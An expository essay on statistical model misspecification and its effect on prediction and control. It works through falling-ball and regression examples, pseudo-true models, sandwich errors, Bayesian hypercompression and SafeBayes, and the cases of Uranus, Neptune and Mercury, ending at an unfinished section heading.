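# Model misspecification and the limits of model-based prediction and control

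## What a model is and how it can differ from its target

A model is misspecified when no values of its parameters would let it reproduce the process it represents. The term comes from statistics, but the problem occurs wherever people use models to forecast or make decisions, including weather and climate science, economics, control engineering, and artificial intelligence, where some systems choose their actions by searching a learned model of their surroundings. Almost every model in use is misspecified to some degree, but many work very well, so it is useful to know which differences between a model and the world lead to poor forecasts or decisions, and when.

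A model here is anything people use to represent a part of the world, such as a set of equations, a computer program or a scale replica. Philosophers of science call that part of the world the target system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives as standard examples the billiard-ball model of a gas, the Bohr model of the atom and the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. The Lotka–Volterra model is a pair of equations containing two population sizes and a few rates. Its target might be the foxes and rabbits of a particular valley, whose numbers also depend on disease, bad winters and farmers.

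People use models mostly for prediction and control. Prediction is working out what will happen, and control is choosing actions to bring about a result. Control tends to require more from a model, because whoever chooses has to know what would follow from actions that perhaps nobody has taken yet.

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who had settled in the United States, gave the best-known warning against confusing a model with its target. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* transcribes the original passages, from a December 1931 lecture to the American Mathematical Society and from his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). Korzybski described a map that shows Dresden, Paris and Warsaw in that order, although a traveller going east reaches Paris first. Such a map would waste the traveller's effort, and in an emergency it might do serious harm. Korzybski concluded that a map is not the territory,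 and in the 1933 version he added that a correct map "has a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness". Later quotations mostly omit this addition, and the essay finds it already missing from S. I. Hayakawa's popular retelling of 1939. The omitted part is the more informative one, because it gives Korzybski's explanation of why maps work when they do, which is that relations on the map match relations on the ground.

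In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, the statistician George Box (1979) made the corresponding point about equations under the heading "All models are wrong but some are useful". His example is the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is a good approximation. Box thought the only question worth asking about such a model was whether it is illuminating and useful, not whether it is true. He also explained why nobody can keep repairing a model until it is right. Suppose a statistician assumes that errors follow the normal bell curve. A critic may object that extreme errors are more common than the curve predicts, then that the errors are skewed to one side, then that each error depends on the one before. Each repair adds parameters and leaves room for another objection.

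Thad Tarpey objected to the slogan in a 2009 talk, whose abstract appears in *All Models are Right, Most are Useless* (2012). He argued that a model is just a means of extracting information from data, an approximation by nature, and that calling it "wrong" can mislead. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Box and Tarpey agree that some approximations are useful. But neither slogan offers a way to tell a good approximation from a bad one, which depends on how the model is wrong.

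### Three errors in the fall of a ball

Suppose someone drops a steel ball from a tower and wants to know when it will land. In the model taught in school, the ball accelerates at a constant rate g, about 9.81 metres per second squared, so a fall from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds. For a 20-metre tower, this gives 2.02 seconds.

The starting point may be wrong. If the tower is really 21 metres high, the ball lands after 2.07 seconds. A parameter may also be wrong. Someone who rounds g up to 10 gets 2.00 seconds. In both cases, a better measurement reduces the error without any change to the model's equation.

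A table-tennis ball dropped in place of the steel ball soon stops accelerating, because it is light and air resistance grows with speed. It then falls at a steady speed, v, of about 9 metres per second. If the resistance grows with the square of the speed, the distance fallen after t seconds is (v²/g) ln cosh(gt/v), and the fall from 20 metres takes 2.86 seconds. The school model's prediction is 0.84 seconds too short because its equation has no term for air resistance, not because of an error in the tape measure or the value of g.

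It is still possible to force the right answer out of the school model, by lowering g to 4.90. The table shows what that buys. (The column with air resistance comes from an equation too. It plays the part of the truth here by stipulation.)

| Height of drop | With air resistance | School model, g = 9.81 | School model, g tuned to 4.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.66 s | 0.64 s | 0.90 s |
| 20 m | 2.86 s | 2.02 s | 2.86 s |
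| 100 m | 11.7 s | 4.5 s | 6.4 s |

The tuned model is right at the height used for tuning but wrong above and below it. At 2 metres it is much less accurate than the untuned model. No single value of g fits all three rows, so the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of parameter values would make it match the true process. The underlying problem is a structural model error, a difference between the form of the model's equations and the form of the system's behaviour. Korzybski's map with Paris in the wrong place has an error of this kind, and redrawing it at another scale would not correct it.

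Misspecification overlaps with idealisation. A modeller idealises on purpose, for example by leaving out the air or treating a planet as a point. The resulting model is usually misspecified by the definition above, but the modeller knows about the departure and has a reason to accept it, sometimes a good one. The philosopher Wendy Parker points out in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that a modeller may leave a causal process out of a simulation, knowing that it operates, to see how much it contributes. If nobody chose the misspecification, there is no such reason for it, and perhaps nobody is watching for its effects.

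Ordinary noise, unlike the error due to the air, shrinks with averaging. Someone timing the fall by hand will stop the watch a little early or late, perhaps by a tenth of a second. Averaging a hundred drops reduces that to about a hundredth of a second, while the 0.84 seconds due to the air remain. The distinction is less sharp than this example suggests, because noise also consists of things the model leaves out. In Box's account, the error term in a statistical model represents the combined effect of all the inputs the modeller omitted, usually because nobody knew of them. Omitting them does no harm as long as the remaining errors behave as the model assumes, for instance by being independent of one another. When they don't, the assumption about noise is itself a structural error, and it can badly distort the results. Box cites a published analysis that wrongly treated successive errors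 as independent. As a result, its t values, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from chance, were inflated about tenfold.

### Taking the model for the system

A person can reason correctly with a misspecified model, but it is a mistake to treat a quantity in the model as if it were the quantity in the world without justification. The justification could be a record of forecasts checked against outcomes, or an argued judgement that the model's assumptions hold well enough for the question at hand.

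In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) define "model-land" as "a hypothetical world in which our simulations are perfect". It is easy to end up there, partly because researchers use the same names for what they simulate and what exists in the world. An economist who simulates household consumption will call the simulated quantity "household consumption", and a climate scientist will do the same with global average temperature. The researchers may know which is which, but their readers often do not, so Thompson and Smith want everyone to distinguish x, the real quantity, from x-model, its simulated counterpart.

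The confusion commonly takes one of three forms, and the first is to read frequencies in the model as probabilities in the world. A forecaster runs a simulation a thousand times from slightly different starting points, finds that 900 runs end within some range, and announces a 90% chance. That figure describes the simulation. Thompson and Smith give an example in which experts who had worked on the models estimated how much the real probability differed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assessment that was current when they wrote put the chance that the global temperature in 2100 would fall inside the climate models' 90% range at only about two in three. This raises the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to roughly 33%. More accurate starting conditions would not close this kind of gap. In chaotic systems, even a slight error in the model's structure can ruin the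 probabilities, which Thompson and Smith call the hawkmoth effect.

Fitted parameters can also be mistaken for properties of the target. The tuned model of the falling ball has a g of 4.90, which gives the best available predictions for a 20-metre tower. Anyone who took that value for a property of the Earth would conclude that gravity had halved and would expect pendulum clocks to run slow. With the steel ball, the fitted g would be close to 9.81 and would agree with the pendulums. That agreement justifies treating the number as real much more than the quality of the fit does.

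The third form is to assume that whatever the model cannot represent is impossible. The school model of the ball cannot represent an awning halfway down the tower, so it gives the awning no probability at all. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* also transcribes *Numerology* (1933), in which the mathematician Eric Temple Bell pictured a careless mapmaker who leaves out a precipice that crosses the highway. A driver at night who assumes the road continues across the blank will probably break his neck.

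Thompson and Smith use the term Big Surprise for an event in which something the simulation cannot mimic turns out to have important consequences. They explain its effect using P(x|I), the probability of x given information I, where I includes the assumption that the model is sound. Ordinary evidence changes the probability of x but leaves I in place, whereas a Big Surprise invalidates I and so makes the old probabilities void. They hold that Big Surprises are much too frequent in applied meteorology, geology and economics, but they give no counts, so this claim is best taken as testimony from people with long experience of forecasting.

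How soon people discover a model's errors depends on the task. In what Thompson and Smith call weather-like tasks, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather, forecasters can repeatedly compare forecasts with outcomes, so they will learn within a season or two if a model does badly in thunderstorms. In climate-like tasks, the outcome arrives too late or only once, so forecasters have to rely on how the model reproduces the past and on expert judgement about its weaknesses. Thompson and Smith say that forecasters can quantify how far to trust a forecast in weather-like tasks, but they also list the belief that models can yield "decision-relevant probabilities" among the signs that a person is living in model-land. Taken literally, the second statement is too strong. The two are consistent if the trust comes from the record of forecasts and outcomes, which the model alone does not supply.

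### From a wrong model to a failed decision

The argument from misspecification to failure needs three premises:

1. The model differs from the system.
2. The difference bears on the question that someone is asking.
3. Nothing corrects the effect of the difference in time.

If all three hold, anyone who relies on the model for that question will get a wrong forecast or choose an action that does not achieve what they wanted.

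People who quote "all models are wrong" as an objection usually establish only that a model differs from its target, which is true of nearly every model, including the ones that work. Engineers use Newtonian mechanics to keep spacecraft from tumbling, although relativity and quantum theory have both shown it to be false. According to Amstat News (2015), putting the newer physics into the attitude control system would make the mathematics intractable for no good reason. Similarly, air slows a falling steel ball as well as a table-tennis ball, but it adds less than a hundredth of a second to a 20-metre fall for a steel ball five centimetres across.

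Box gave Premise 2 a simple form. The error in the answer roughly equals the size of the departure from the model's assumptions multiplied by the answer's sensitivity to that departure, so a tiny departure can ruin an answer that is sensitive enough, while a large one does little harm if the sensitivity is near zero. His example compares two standard statistical procedures that assume normally distributed data. Bartlett's test, which compares the spread of several groups, gives badly wrong results when the tails of the distribution are a little too heavy, even when the departure is too slight for the usual checks to detect. Analysis of variance, which compares the groups' averages, is barely affected. Whether the same departure in the same data matters therefore depends on the question the statistician is asking.

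For premise 3, consider a control problem. Suppose that someone wants to drop the table-tennis ball from the tower into a cart that rolls past below at one metre per second. Using the school model, they let go when the cart is 2.02 metres short of the spot. The ball lands 0.84 seconds late, when the cart is already 0.84 metres past. On the second try they let go 0.84 seconds earlier, and from then on they hit the cart every time, even though their equation is as wrong as before. With only one ball and one cart, they could not make this correction. Weather services routinely adjust the raw output of their models for known biases before they issue a forecast. Premise 3 therefore has many chances to fail in weather-like tasks, which is good for anyone who depends on the model, but few in climate-like tasks.

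Parker's *Model Evaluation* gives the best reply to the view that a false model deserves no trust and succeeds only by luck. Parker judges a model by whether it is adequate for a purpose, because judging it only by how accurately and completely it represents its target sets an ideal of perfect representation that no model meets. A model is adequate on a particular occasion if using it then achieves the purpose, even by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if it is very likely to achieve the purpose across uses of that type, and such reliable success is hard to put down to luck. Parker's example of this second sense is a storm-surge model at the US National Hurricane Center, which is adequate if forecasters who use it in their usual way, under usual conditions, are very likely to predict correctly whether the sea will exceed hazardous levels at given places on the coast within 48 hours.

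By this standard, whether the school model is better with g at 9.81 or at 4.90 depends on the height in question. Climate scientists have applied the same principle. Some models in CMIP6, then the latest international comparison, gave estimates of future warming well above those made in earlier decades. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* recounts that scientists gave some of these models less or no weight when estimating future warming but kept using them for certain other variables.

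Adequacy is not a property of the model and its target alone. It also depends on who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. A simplification in a forecasting model may happen to amplify the errors that forecasters typically make in estimating the starting conditions, and the same model might do well with a different way of estimating them. Large errors in two parts of a model may cancel, so that correcting one of them makes the forecast worse. (This last is an inference from Parker's remark that a model can be adequate because its errors compensate for one another.)

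On this view, models can still be worth using, but trust in them is harder to justify. Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, argued that when a climate model's output fits the observations, the fit may confirm that the model is adequate for a particular purpose, but does not confirm the model itself. Evidence that a model is adequate for one purpose therefore does not show, without further argument, that it is adequate for another. The tuned ball model, for example, is perfect at 20 metres and useless at 2.

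One objection to judging models by their adequacy for a purpose is that often nobody can tell whether a model is adequate. Writing about climate models in 2014, Katzav therefore proposed that scientists drop the standard and ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities, meaning roughly things we have no good reason to rule out. *Model Evaluation* replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, though an easier one to achieve, and that when we don't know whether a model is adequate, our ignorance is real and not a fault of the standard. This reply seems right, but it leaves a problem for tasks like climate modelling. A direct test of adequacy would need many cases of the kind in question, and at most one of the emission scenarios that climate scientists simulate will ever occur.

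Jacqueline Mae Wallis raises a different difficulty, about processed datasets, which Parker and Alisa Bokulich want to judge by adequacy for purpose too. In microbiome research, different people often generate and use the data, and Wallis argues that this can stop adequacy for purpose from being a good tool of evaluation. Those who generate the data would have to check their work against purposes that someone else will choose later.

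## What a learner settles on when every available model is wrong

The school model of the falling ball gave the right time for a 20-metre drop once someone had tuned g to 4.90. Statistical methods automatically tune parameters to fit many observations at once, and they return values even when none are right.

Suppose the truth is y = x², and a researcher who does not know this fits a straight line, y = a + bx. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each measurement of y has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model is misspecified because no straight line can match the curve. The line with the smallest average squared error is y = x − 1/6, and its typical error is about 0.07, which would be good enough for many purposes. The table shows how the fit changes if the researcher collects data over a different range of x, and what the fitted lines predict at x = 2,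 where y is really 4.

| Inputs used for fitting | Best line | Typical error on those inputs | Predicted y at x = 2 | Input chosen to get y = 4 | What that input yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | y = x − 1/6 | 0.07 | 1.83 | 4.17 | 17.4 |
| 0 to 2 | y = 2x − 2/3 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 5.4 |
| 1 to 2 | y = 3x − 13/6 | 0.07 | 3.83 | 2.06 | 4.2 |

The slope of the best-fitting line is twice the midpoint of the inputs, so it depends on where the researcher sampled. Two researchers could publish slopes of 1 and 3 for the same system without either making a calculation error. If the true relationship were linear, both would find the same slope.

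Using the first line at x = 2 is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions or inputs a model was fitted on and those it is used on. The prediction there is about 2.2 too low, but the attempt to produce a 4 overshoots by more than 13. Because the line rises too slowly, anyone who uses it to choose an input picks one far outside the data, where the line is even less accurate.

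### Kullback–Leibler divergence and the pseudo-true model

Statisticians need a measure of distance to say which wrong model is closest to the truth. The usual one is based on log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.22 when an event occurs that the forecaster had given an 80% chance, and 4.6 when the forecaster had given it a 1% chance.

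The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra log-loss from predicting with one distribution when another generates the data. If g is the true distribution and f the model, it is the average of ln g(y) − ln f(y) over data drawn from g. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Someone who gives a fair coin an 80% chance of heads has an average log-loss of 0.916 per toss, against 0.693 for someone who knows it is fair, so the divergence is about 0.223.

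A line alone gives no probabilities, so the researcher adds the standard assumption that y is normally distributed around the line with some standard deviation σ, the same for every x. The log-loss of an observation is then its squared error divided by 2σ², plus a term that depends only on σ, so the line with the smallest average squared error also has the smallest KL divergence. The best σ is that line's root-mean-square error, 0.075 to three decimals.

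The pseudo-true model is the member of a misspecified family that is closest to the truth in this sense. In the example it is y = x − 1/6 with σ = 0.075, and its KL divergence from the truth is ln(0.075/0.01), or about 2.0. When the outcome depends on an input, the average in the definition also runs over the inputs, so the best line changes when the researcher samples inputs from a different region.

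The pseudo-true model can be useful. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that, for linear models of this kind, it has the lowest squared error of any model in the class, and its σ² equals its average squared error. They call this second property reliability. It holds only on average, and only for inputs like those in the data. For example, the line from the first row is 0.17 too low at x = 0 and 0.08 too high at x = 0.5, and about 98% of its σ² comes from the bend in the curve rather than from noise.

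### How learning methods arrive there

Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameter values that give the observed data the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest total log-loss. The average log-loss of any given line approaches its expected value as data accumulate, by the law of large numbers. That expected value equals the line's KL divergence from the truth plus a constant shared by every line. So the maximum-likelihood line approaches the line with the lowest KL divergence, provided there is a single best one and some technical conditions hold.

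White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that when the model is misspecified, the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, though that limit may not be correct for the parameters the researcher cares about. The standard significance tests become invalid. White supplied replacements that remain usable, along with several tests for detecting misspecification.

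Bayesian updating leads to the same result. The researcher starts with a prior probability for each candidate, multiplies it by the probability that the candidate gives to the data, and rescales to get the posterior. Each observation changes the log odds between two candidates by the difference in their log-losses, which on average is the difference in their KL divergences.

With σ fixed at 0.075, a rival line with slope 0.9 that passes through the midpoint of the best line has an average log-likelihood about 0.074 lower per observation. If the two lines start at even odds, the odds in favour of slope 1 will typically be around 1,600 to one after 100 observations and 2.5 million to one after 200. These odds are strong evidence for slope 1 over slope 0.9, but they don't measure whether either line is true. If the parabola had been among the candidates, the odds favouring it over the best line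 would have grown by a factor of about 7.5 with every observation.

According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), Berk (1966) and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) helped to establish that the posterior concentrates around the candidate with the lowest KL divergence from the true distribution. The result needs regularity conditions, and the strongest theorems of this type require considerably more than when the model is correct.

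A posterior can also strongly favour one of two hypotheses that are equally wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in a longer first version of their paper under the same title, consider someone who believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, when it is really fair. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each extra tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, 55 heads and 45 tails would give odds of about a million to one for the 80% hypothesis. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

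### Why standard errors need a sandwich

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if researchers collected new data. The usual formula for it assumes that the model is correct. In *5601 Notes*, Geyer (2003) derives a formula for use when the model is wrong.

The estimate is the parameter value where the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. When it is close to the pseudo-true value, the distance between the two is roughly the log-likelihood's slope at the pseudo-true value divided by its curvature. Let J be the average curvature per observation, with its sign reversed to make it positive, and let V be the variance of the slope that each observation contributes. With n observations, the variance of the estimate is then about V/(nJ²). With several parameters, J and V are matrices and the formula becomes J⁻¹VJ⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich because V lies between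 two copies of J⁻¹. V and J are equal when the model is correct, which reduces the single-parameter formula to the usual 1/(nJ), but they generally differ when the model is misspecified.

In the straight-line example with 100 observations, the usual formula gives the slope a standard error of 0.026, whereas the sandwich gives 0.033. The usual figure is too low because the formula assumes that errors are equally large everywhere, when the line actually misses by most at the two ends of the range, where points have the most influence on its slope. A 95% interval computed from the usual formula therefore contains the best slope only about 88% of the time. Bayesians have the same problem, since the posterior's width follows the usual formula and not the sandwich, as Jewson explains.

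The sandwich estimator corrects the uncertainty about the pseudo-true slope, but it does not bring the pseudo-true model closer to the truth. With 10,000 observations at x values between 0 and 1, the corrected 95% interval for the height of the line at x = 2 is 1.83 plus or minus 0.01. With a million, the interval would be ten times narrower, and the true height would still be 4. Jewson contrasts misspecification, which more data generally cannot relieve, with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate.

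It is also unclear what such a parameter means. In the example, the slope of 1 is only an average over the sampled range. Cosma Shalizi (2026), in *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, lists how to interpret parameters in misspecified models among the things he would like to understand better. This is a problem whenever someone wants the parameter for its own sake, whether it is a physical constant or a person's preferences inferred from their choices.

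### When the posterior settles on something worse

In the cases so far, the learner has at least ended up with the best model available. Grünwald and van Ommen show that Bayesian updating can fail to do this at realistic sample sizes, even in a regression problem that looks harmless.

A fair coin toss determines how each observation is generated. On heads, x is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise with an average of zero. On tails, the observation is exactly (0, 0). The learner considers polynomials of every degree up to 50, each with normal noise whose size is assumed to be the same at every x. Only that assumption about the noise size is wrong. The pseudo-true model is the flat line y = 0, which is the true average of y at every x, and the prior gives the simplest model a substantial probability.

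After 100 observations, about half of them at the origin, the posterior average is a curve that passes through zero at x = 0 and strays far from zero almost everywhere else. As the sample grows, the posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree. If the learner trains only on the noisy points, for which the model is correct, the fit is very good.

The 2014 version contains a larger experiment, with up to 50 input variables of which only four matter. For roughly the first hundred observations, the learner's average squared error was about three times that of the best available model. The learner was also overconfident, since its predictions were less accurate than its own error estimates implied. It recovered at very large sample sizes, but recovery took longer when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 variables instead of 50. When the model was correct, the extra variables made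 essentially no difference. Common alternatives to Bayesian model selection, including cross-validation, also did badly on these data.

The points at the origin cause trouble, even though they lie exactly on the curve that the learner ought to find, because the noise there is zero and no single candidate can have little noise at x = 0 and a lot elsewhere. But a Bayesian forecast averages over all the candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities. An average of many wiggly curves that agree at the origin and disagree elsewhere is precise at x = 0 and less precise away from it, so it partly reproduces the uneven noise. Half the data lie at the origin, and the average reduces log-loss there by more than the wrong curves increase it everywhere else.

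As a result, the averaged forecast has a lower total log-loss on the data than the pseudo-true model, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. The name comes from data compression, where log-loss corresponds to code length. Hypercompression is almost impossible if the model and prior are right. In one run, by about the 90th observation, an event had occurred that had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or less than one in ten trillion, under the learner's own assumptions.

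This also explains how the posterior can go wrong without contradicting a well-known theorem that goes back to Barron. The theorem guarantees that, even under misspecification, the total log-loss of Bayesian forecasts will on average exceed that of the pseudo-true model by only a small amount. But it applies to the averaged forecast, which can have low log-loss even when the members being averaged are individually poor. Low log-loss implies low squared error for a single member of the model, but not for an average of members. Ordinary Bayesian updating is therefore adequate here for someone who only wants forecasts with low log-loss, but not for someone who wants the right curve.

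The problem cannot arise if the family of models is convex, meaning it already contains every average of its members, because then no average can be closer to the truth than the best member. Families of ordinary regression models are not convex, and adding all the averages would make them unmanageable.

Grünwald and van Ommen could experiment only with finite samples and finitely many candidates, so they do not claim to have proved that the posterior can stay wrong forever. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) gives a proof for a more artificial problem, in which the candidates are rules that sort examples into two classes. One rule is good, and infinitely many others are worse but make no mistakes on an "easy" portion of the examples. However much data arrives, some bad rule will by luck have a perfect record. With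 a common type of prior, the posterior keeps preferring these lucky rules, although which rule is lucky keeps changing. When the best rule errs on 20% of new examples, the Bayesian classifier can go on erring on nearly 36%.

### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen propose giving the data less weight as a remedy. They raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. At η = 0.5, a hundred observations count roughly as much as fifty.

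For a small enough η, the procedure is mathematically the same as ordinary updating with a different, correctly specified model, so the usual convergence theorems apply. The posterior then gathers around the pseudo-true model, but more slowly, by a factor of about 1/η.

The right η depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate it. The obvious Bayesian method, picking the η whose forecasts had the lowest total log-loss, tends to select a value near 1 because hypercompression makes the log-loss misleadingly low there. SafeBayes, an algorithm Grünwald proposed in 2012, scores the forecasts differently. Before each new observation, it computes the posterior from the earlier ones. It then records the expected log-loss of predicting the new observation with a single candidate drawn at random from that posterior, so averaging the forecasts of poor candidates can no longer produce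 a good score. The algorithm repeats this for a range of values of η and keeps the one with the lowest total.

In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4, and the fitted curve stayed close to the flat line. Across the experiments, SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong and was hardly worse when the model was right.

It is less certain how often this happens outside constructed examples. In 2014, Grünwald and van Ommen called their set-up "evilly chosen" and wrote that whether similar things occur in real-world data "needs further study". By 2017, they could cite work by De Heide in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed ordinary updating on several real data sets. *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) applied a version of SafeBayes to models that represent a network's members as points in a geometric space.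 The method selected a learning rate below 1 for every real network tested.

A learning rate below 1 is weak evidence of hypercompression by itself, though. In one of the 2014 experiments, SafeBayes usually chose 1/2 or 1/4 even when both the model and the prior were correct, which changed the predictions little. The size of the improvement in predictions is better evidence, and by that measure De Heide's comparisons count for more.

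### Other ways to generalise Bayesian updating

SafeBayes is one of the generalised Bayes methods, which modify the updating rule to allow for a wrong model. Researchers now choose the learning rate for various purposes. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) selects it so that estimates of causal effects have little bias and their intervals contain the true effect at the stated rate. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) treats the learning rate as an unknown to infer.

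No method for choosing the learning rate seems to work everywhere. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026), which proposes another method, cites a 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin in which no single method consistently resolved severe misspecification.

Jewson makes the general point that a single learning rate may not be enough, because different quantities can need different rates. In the straight-line example, the learning rate would have to be about 0.64 to match the sandwich standard error for the slope. It should be 1 for the height of the line at the middle of the data, where the usual standard error is already right. Some newer methods therefore adjust the shape of the posterior directly.

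Another approach replaces log-loss with a different measure of fit. Log-loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so a few outliers can move the pseudo-true model a long way. If one in a hundred measurements in the example were wrongly entered as 10, the best line would rise by about 0.1 at the middle of the range, which is more than its typical error before. Jewson surveys alternatives that limit the influence of such points. When the model is correct, many of these still find the true parameters, with some loss of efficiency. When it is wrong, they settle on different parameter values from those that minimise KL divergence, so which wrong model is best depends on which errors the researcher decides matter.

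In the supplement to their 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that some problems with misspecification are beyond both generalised Bayes and SafeBayes. For example, a learning rate cannot repair the line fitted between 0 and 1. With 10,000 observations, an η of 0.4 would widen the usual Bayesian interval for the line's height at x = 2 by about 60%, but the interval would still be centred on 1.83 and fall far short of 4.

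### Adding a term for what the model leaves out

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan took a different approach in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), which was to represent the structural error explicitly. In simplified form, their equation is:

observation = model output at (x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the discrepancy δ(x) is an unknown function that describes the difference between reality and the model's output at its best parameter values. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave δ a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over curves that expresses how large and how smooth the discrepancy is likely to be. They then used the data to update beliefs about θ and δ together.

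Between 0 and 1, this helps the researcher with the straight line, because the line and the discrepancy can add up to the parabola. But the data determine only the sum. A slope of 1 with a discrepancy of x² − x + 1/6 fits perfectly, and so does any other slope with a matching discrepancy, such as a slope of 0 with x². Only the prior can make one slope more probable than another, and a prior that just gives more weight to small discrepancies will favour slopes near 1.

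Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan examined this problem in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), using a simple simulated machine whose true behaviour they knew. When they ignored the discrepancy between the model and the machine, their estimates were biased and overconfident. When they included the discrepancy with a vague prior, predictions within the range of the data were correct, but they recovered the true physical parameter only when the prior contained realistic information about the discrepancy.

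Such information is often available for an idealised equation, because people know where the idealisation causes little error. Air resistance vanishes as speed approaches zero, so the school model is accurate at the start of a fall, and measurements from the first few centimetres would give a g close to 9.81 even for a table-tennis ball. Similarly, suppose the researcher wants b to be the rate at which y starts to rise from x = 0, and knows independently that the discrepancy and its slope are both zero there. Then a and b must both be zero, which is correct for a parabola, and the discrepancy accounts for the whole curve.

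Knowing the right parameters would still not give the researcher the value at x = 2. Beyond the data, a standard Gaussian process drifts back towards its prior average while its uncertainty grows. The forecast would be vague, which is better than a confident 1.83, but to predict 4 the researcher would have to know how the discrepancy continues outside the measured range.

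## How a wrong model is detected, and why it can escape detection

A researcher who used the line fitted between 0 and 1 to predict the value at x = 2 would expect 1.83 but measure about 4. The discrepancy shows that something is wrong, but the straight line is only one possible cause. The instrument might be faulty, someone might have set the input incorrectly, or something external might have disturbed the apparatus.

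The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a theory never predicts an observation by itself. The prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing unknown is interfering. If the predicted observation does not occur, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false.

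In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Naomi Oreskes gives the example of stellar parallax. If the Earth orbits the Sun, as Copernicus proposed, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers found no shift, and many rejected Copernicus's model. But they had assumed that the stars were close enough for the shift to be visible. Even for the nearest star, the shift is less than an arcsecond (1/3600 of a degree), and the best instruments of the sixteenth century were accurate only to about an arcminute, or 60 arcseconds.

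### Uranus and Mercury

In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus and Mercury departed from the paths that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They attributed each discrepancy to an unseen planet, which was correct only for Uranus.

Alexis Bouvard published tables predicting the positions of Uranus in 1821. By the early 1830s the planet was about half an arcminute from its predicted place, and by the mid-1840s about two arcminutes, or a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon. Some astronomers suspected the old observations, and George Airy, the British Astronomer Royal, wondered whether gravity departed from Newton's law at such distances. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of every large planet, and calculated where another would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin searched near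 Le Verrier's predicted position and found Neptune on the first night, less than a degree away.

Mercury's residual, the motion that the theory left unexplained, was much smaller. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts by about 575 arcseconds per century. The pull of the other planets explains about 532 of these. Le Verrier put the residual at 38 arcseconds in 1859, and Simon Newcomb later corrected it to 43. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. When a country doctor reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, Le Verrier took it for a planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, during eclipses and on dates when it should have crossed the Sun, but never confirmed a sighting.

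Einstein explained the residual in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory. In general relativity, the perihelion of an orbit advances by an extra 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) radians per revolution, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this is about 0.104 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 revolutions it completes in a century. The formula has no parameter that anyone could have tuned to get this result.

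Astronomers could not have judged from the size of the residuals whether Newton's theory was wrong, since the residuals were larger for Uranus, where the theory held, than for Mercury, where it failed. The pattern of the residuals was more informative. Uranus had run ahead of its expected motion and then fallen behind, as it would if it had overtaken another planet in about 1822, so astronomers could infer where in the sky to look. The signal was strong enough for Le Verrier to get the direction right even though the planet he predicted was about twice as heavy as Neptune and a fifth further from the Sun. The steady drift of Mercury's perihelion indicated no particular direction, and a planet, a ring of small bodies or a slightly flattened Sun could all have caused it.

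A slight change to the law of gravity could also explain the drift in Mercury's orbit. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall showed that the drift would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Like lowering g to 4.90 for the table-tennis ball, this made the model fit the case used to tune it. But the same exponent would add about 140 arcseconds per century to the motion of the Moon's closest point to the Earth, and Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's orbit ruled that out early in the twentieth century. Brown's comparison was an out-of-sample test, which checks a model's predictions against data not used to build it.

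Before anyone searched for either planet, an astronomer could have seen that the evidence for Vulcan was weaker than the evidence for Neptune had been. But the 1859 residuals in Mercury's motion would not have shown that Newton's theory was at fault. That became a reasonable suspicion only as the searches for Vulcan failed and the other proposed repairs conflicted with other observations.

### Can anyone verify a model of an open system?

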